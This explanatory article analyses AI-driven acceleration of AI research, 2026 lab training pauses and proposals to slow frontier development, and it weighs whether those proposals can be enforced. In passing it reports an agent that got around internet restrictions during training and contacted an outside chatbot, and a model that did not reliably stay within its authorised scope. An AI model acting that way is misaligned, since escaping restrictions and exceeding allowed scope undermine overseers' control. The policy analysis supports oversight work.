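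Suppose a lab triples the efficiency of its methods, which makes its models about 7 points more capable. New ideas get harder to find, so the next tripling takes about three times as much research effort. If each point of capability adds 9% to research effort, the better models raise it 1.9-fold, and extra people and chips have to provide the remaining factor of 1.6. At 15% per point, the models would provide almost the whole increase. Above that, each tripling would take less time than the one before.

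So the loop does not yet seem to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough, and its result depends heavily on the inputs. They also cite an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year. That figure puts the return to research at 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so the loop would already sustain itself. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

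The loop could also strengthen for a while and then run out of improvements to make. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed. However good AI gets at improving that software, it can at most double the speed. AI might likewise get much better at problems whose answers are easy to check, including much of AI research, while improving more slowly at the rest of the economy's work.

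### What is left for outsiders

METR's figures give a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's progress now depends on AI. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or about 38% of current progress. The labs now make the same progress sooner, but this doesn't mean that outsiders contribute less than before. A published method that equalled ten days of progress at the old pace equals little more than five at the new one.

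Outsiders can use AI for research too, but they don't have the labs' unreleased models or their chips. An outside agent speeds up the loop only if a lab's researchers choose it over their own company's tools. Training environments are different, because labs buy them to improve the models that do the research.

As long as the product of the three links stays below 1, progress depends on growth in people and chips, so the customers and investors who fund that growth matter. Above 1, a lab could keep accelerating without it. Even then, compounding would not increase the time saved by an outsider's one-off gain.

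### What the labs stopped

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos model back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably cost the company a large part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The pauses that followed affected training as well as releases:

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
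| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced at the time |
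| November | Anthropic | The start of initial training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI announced its August pause after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported. The September pause followed an incident in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wanted to use the November delay to protect the new model's parameters better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

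The labs continued much of their work. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so the August pause did not stop its main training.

Anthropic's other measures may matter as much as the delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, including people who had led work on capabilities. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety work.

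No public measure of progress shows an effect from the pauses, but pauses this short would be hard to detect. The best models gain about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a complete halt of two weeks would reduce that gain by about half a point, and one of six weeks by less than two. METR assessed progress from August to October, when both companies had paused some of their training, and still found faster progress at Anthropic.

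Rivals also kept releasing models. Google has released four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October and says the 18 November version leads an independent index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had probably started work on them long before others paused, so the releases are not evidence that it sped up in response.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would probably move the date of transformative AI by less than six weeks. If Anthropic would otherwise have been first by four weeks, a rival would get there first and the date would move by only four weeks. If Anthropic would have come second, its delay would not move the date at all, unless rivals felt less pressure and slowed down too. Anthropic's researchers can also keep looking for better methods,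 and test them on the idle chips, before the training starts.

### Amodei's speed limit

The proposals made in 2026 could slow the labs by much more than six weeks. In June Anthropic suggested a worldwide arrangement for slowing or pausing AI. It cited arms-control treaties as a loose model and wanted reliable evidence that the leading labs had slowed, according to Scientific American. It did not say how this would work.

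Amodei's September essay was more specific about the order of steps. Frontier companies would first bring in outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

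In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies that would leave smaller ones alone. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers could block training, release or internal use. The law would also require embedded evaluators. Its last two parts would affect the pace most directly:

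- *A speed limit on AI that builds AI.* For 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a much more capable new model to develop further frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- *Capability thresholds.* An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on compute, but he did not propose any levels.

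La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. As a rough example of how much a wait might slow a lab, suppose the lab finishes a better model every 45 days, roughly as Anthropic did between July and October, and each model speeds up research by 10% over the one before. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the lab would work with its previous model for about a third of the time, which would slow its research by around 3%, or ten days a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would always keep it one or two models behind and slow its research by 12 to 17%, or six to nine weeks a year.

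The 10% is a guess, and the law would apply only to models that were much more capable than earlier ones. If one new model could double the pace of research, the wait would matter far more. The limit would therefore have more effect as the feedback became stronger and more dangerous, though the feedback seems modest now.

### Pachocki's common gauge

Limits on capability need a measure that several labs can use. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The calculation starts from the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next:

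log-perplexity = − average of ln(probability of the correct next piece)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would score 0. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores on text from its internal code, which it had kept out of training. The table converts each score into a typical probability for the correct piece, assuming that OpenAI used the natural logarithm, as above.

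| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in the score can thus accompany large changes in what a model can do. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki wants an industry standard to set the first limit, but Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he did not name one. Sam Altman supported the plan, and reportedly no other developer had agreed to it.

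Pachocki listed several problems himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Labs test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. As models approach that score, ever smaller improvements could bring larger gains in ability.

The most important problem for outside firms is that perplexity mainly reflects a model's initial training. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The same should be true of most prompts, agent software and practice tasks, so a lab could stay at the agreed limit and keep improving its models with a supplier's practice tasks or the ideas behind someone else's agent.

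### Christiano's pause on methods

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2023 that work like his on RLHF had moved the date of transformative AI by only days, now wants the labs to slow down. He recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but speaks for himself. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if labs took no precautions that slowed them much.

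Christiano wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' parameters and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and the labs could no longer risk stopping even if they saw it going wrong. In lectures he and Wiblin published this autumn, Christiano argues more broadly for slowing down now, so that the security and institutions needed to slow down later are in place. His 2023 argument for using up an overhang early assumed that later years would be more valuable, and he now thinks some of the danger is only months away.

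His pause would not restrict chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, chips provide 56% of the growth in effective compute. A year without new methods would then set the labs back about five months. The delay would be shorter if researchers saved up ideas during the pause and tried them afterwards, and longer if AI is already making methods improve faster than threefold a year.

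### Who would have to stop

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What would trigger the limit | A new lab or open-weight developer | A supplier or customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first essay | Frontier companies in democracies, later other countries | Not specified | Only at the frontier | Not covered |
| Amodei's second essay | Frontier companies under a US law | A much more capable model, or a level set by an agency | Only at the frontier | Not covered |
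| Pachocki's plan | Developers that agree to it | A perplexity score, not yet chosen | Only if it agrees and reaches the score | Not covered |
| Christiano's pause | Frontier labs | Inadequate protection against theft | Not addressed | Not addressed |

None of the four plans would stop the software company from improving its agent. They target developers with the money and chips to build the largest models, which is reasonable if outsiders' contributions are mostly small and replaceable. But they don't cover research that labs can copy. University groups could keep publishing better training methods during Christiano's pause, which would work as intended only if the labs also didn't use those methods.

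An open-weight developer a few months behind the frontier would pose a different problem. It could reach a forbidden level later without having signed anything, and nobody could recall the model once it was released. A US law could stop an American company from doing this if the company still counted as a frontier developer, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company. Christiano's condition fits open-weight models especially badly, since their developers give the parameters to everybody.

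Some politicians want a limit that applies whether or not a developer is ahead. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

### Can anyone check?

*Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders would know that Anthropic had paused, since Anthropic alone knew the original training date and decides when the safety work is good enough to go ahead. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The paper therefore accepts that there was some delay.

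Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had much the same access to new models as employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They could confirm that a training run had not begun. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because much research can make a model both safer and more capable. In its earlier assessment, METR was not allowed to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Evaluators would need that information to enforce the waiting period.

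Anthropic has also set a poor precedent in assessing its own research. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. In its autumn assessment, METR found something close to such a speedup.

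### The other objections

Many critics fear that a lab that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's first essay, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China by other means, such as chip export restrictions, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Followers would also slow somewhat if the leaders had less for them to copy.

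American labs still need a way to slow down together. Competition law makes this difficult because rivals who agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In November, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published advice on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A law that bound every frontier company at once would avoid the problem.

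Others think regulation would mainly protect the companies that already lead. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the costs of new rules and influence the standards more easily than newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the labs would write the rules and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. Exempting smaller firms addresses part of this complaint, but a newcomer would face the full costs just as it began to compete seriously with the leaders.

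The exemption also creates a risk, because a small company with a much more efficient training method could reach the frontier before any agency noticed. A limit on compute would miss such a company, and Amodei's capability thresholds would catch it only if somebody tested its models.

Pausing can also build up an overhang, since builders keep installing chips while the labs hold back. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises by about 11% in six weeks, so a lab could train a somewhat larger model than it had planned. That would offset part of the delay, though the lab would keep any security or alignment improvements it made during the pause. The risk grows with a longer pause, especially if the labs all resume at once. Amodei's thresholds and Pachocki's limit handle this better than a fixed delay because they would still apply to a model trained on the extra chips.

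Slower progress at the frontier labs would make some outside work more important. If a limit halved the labs' pace, a method that now equals five days of their progress would equal ten, as long as the labs were still allowed to use it. The software company's improvements would also stay useful for longer before the next model made them unnecessary. Under a limit on perplexity, agents like the company's could become one of the main ways AI kept getting more capable.
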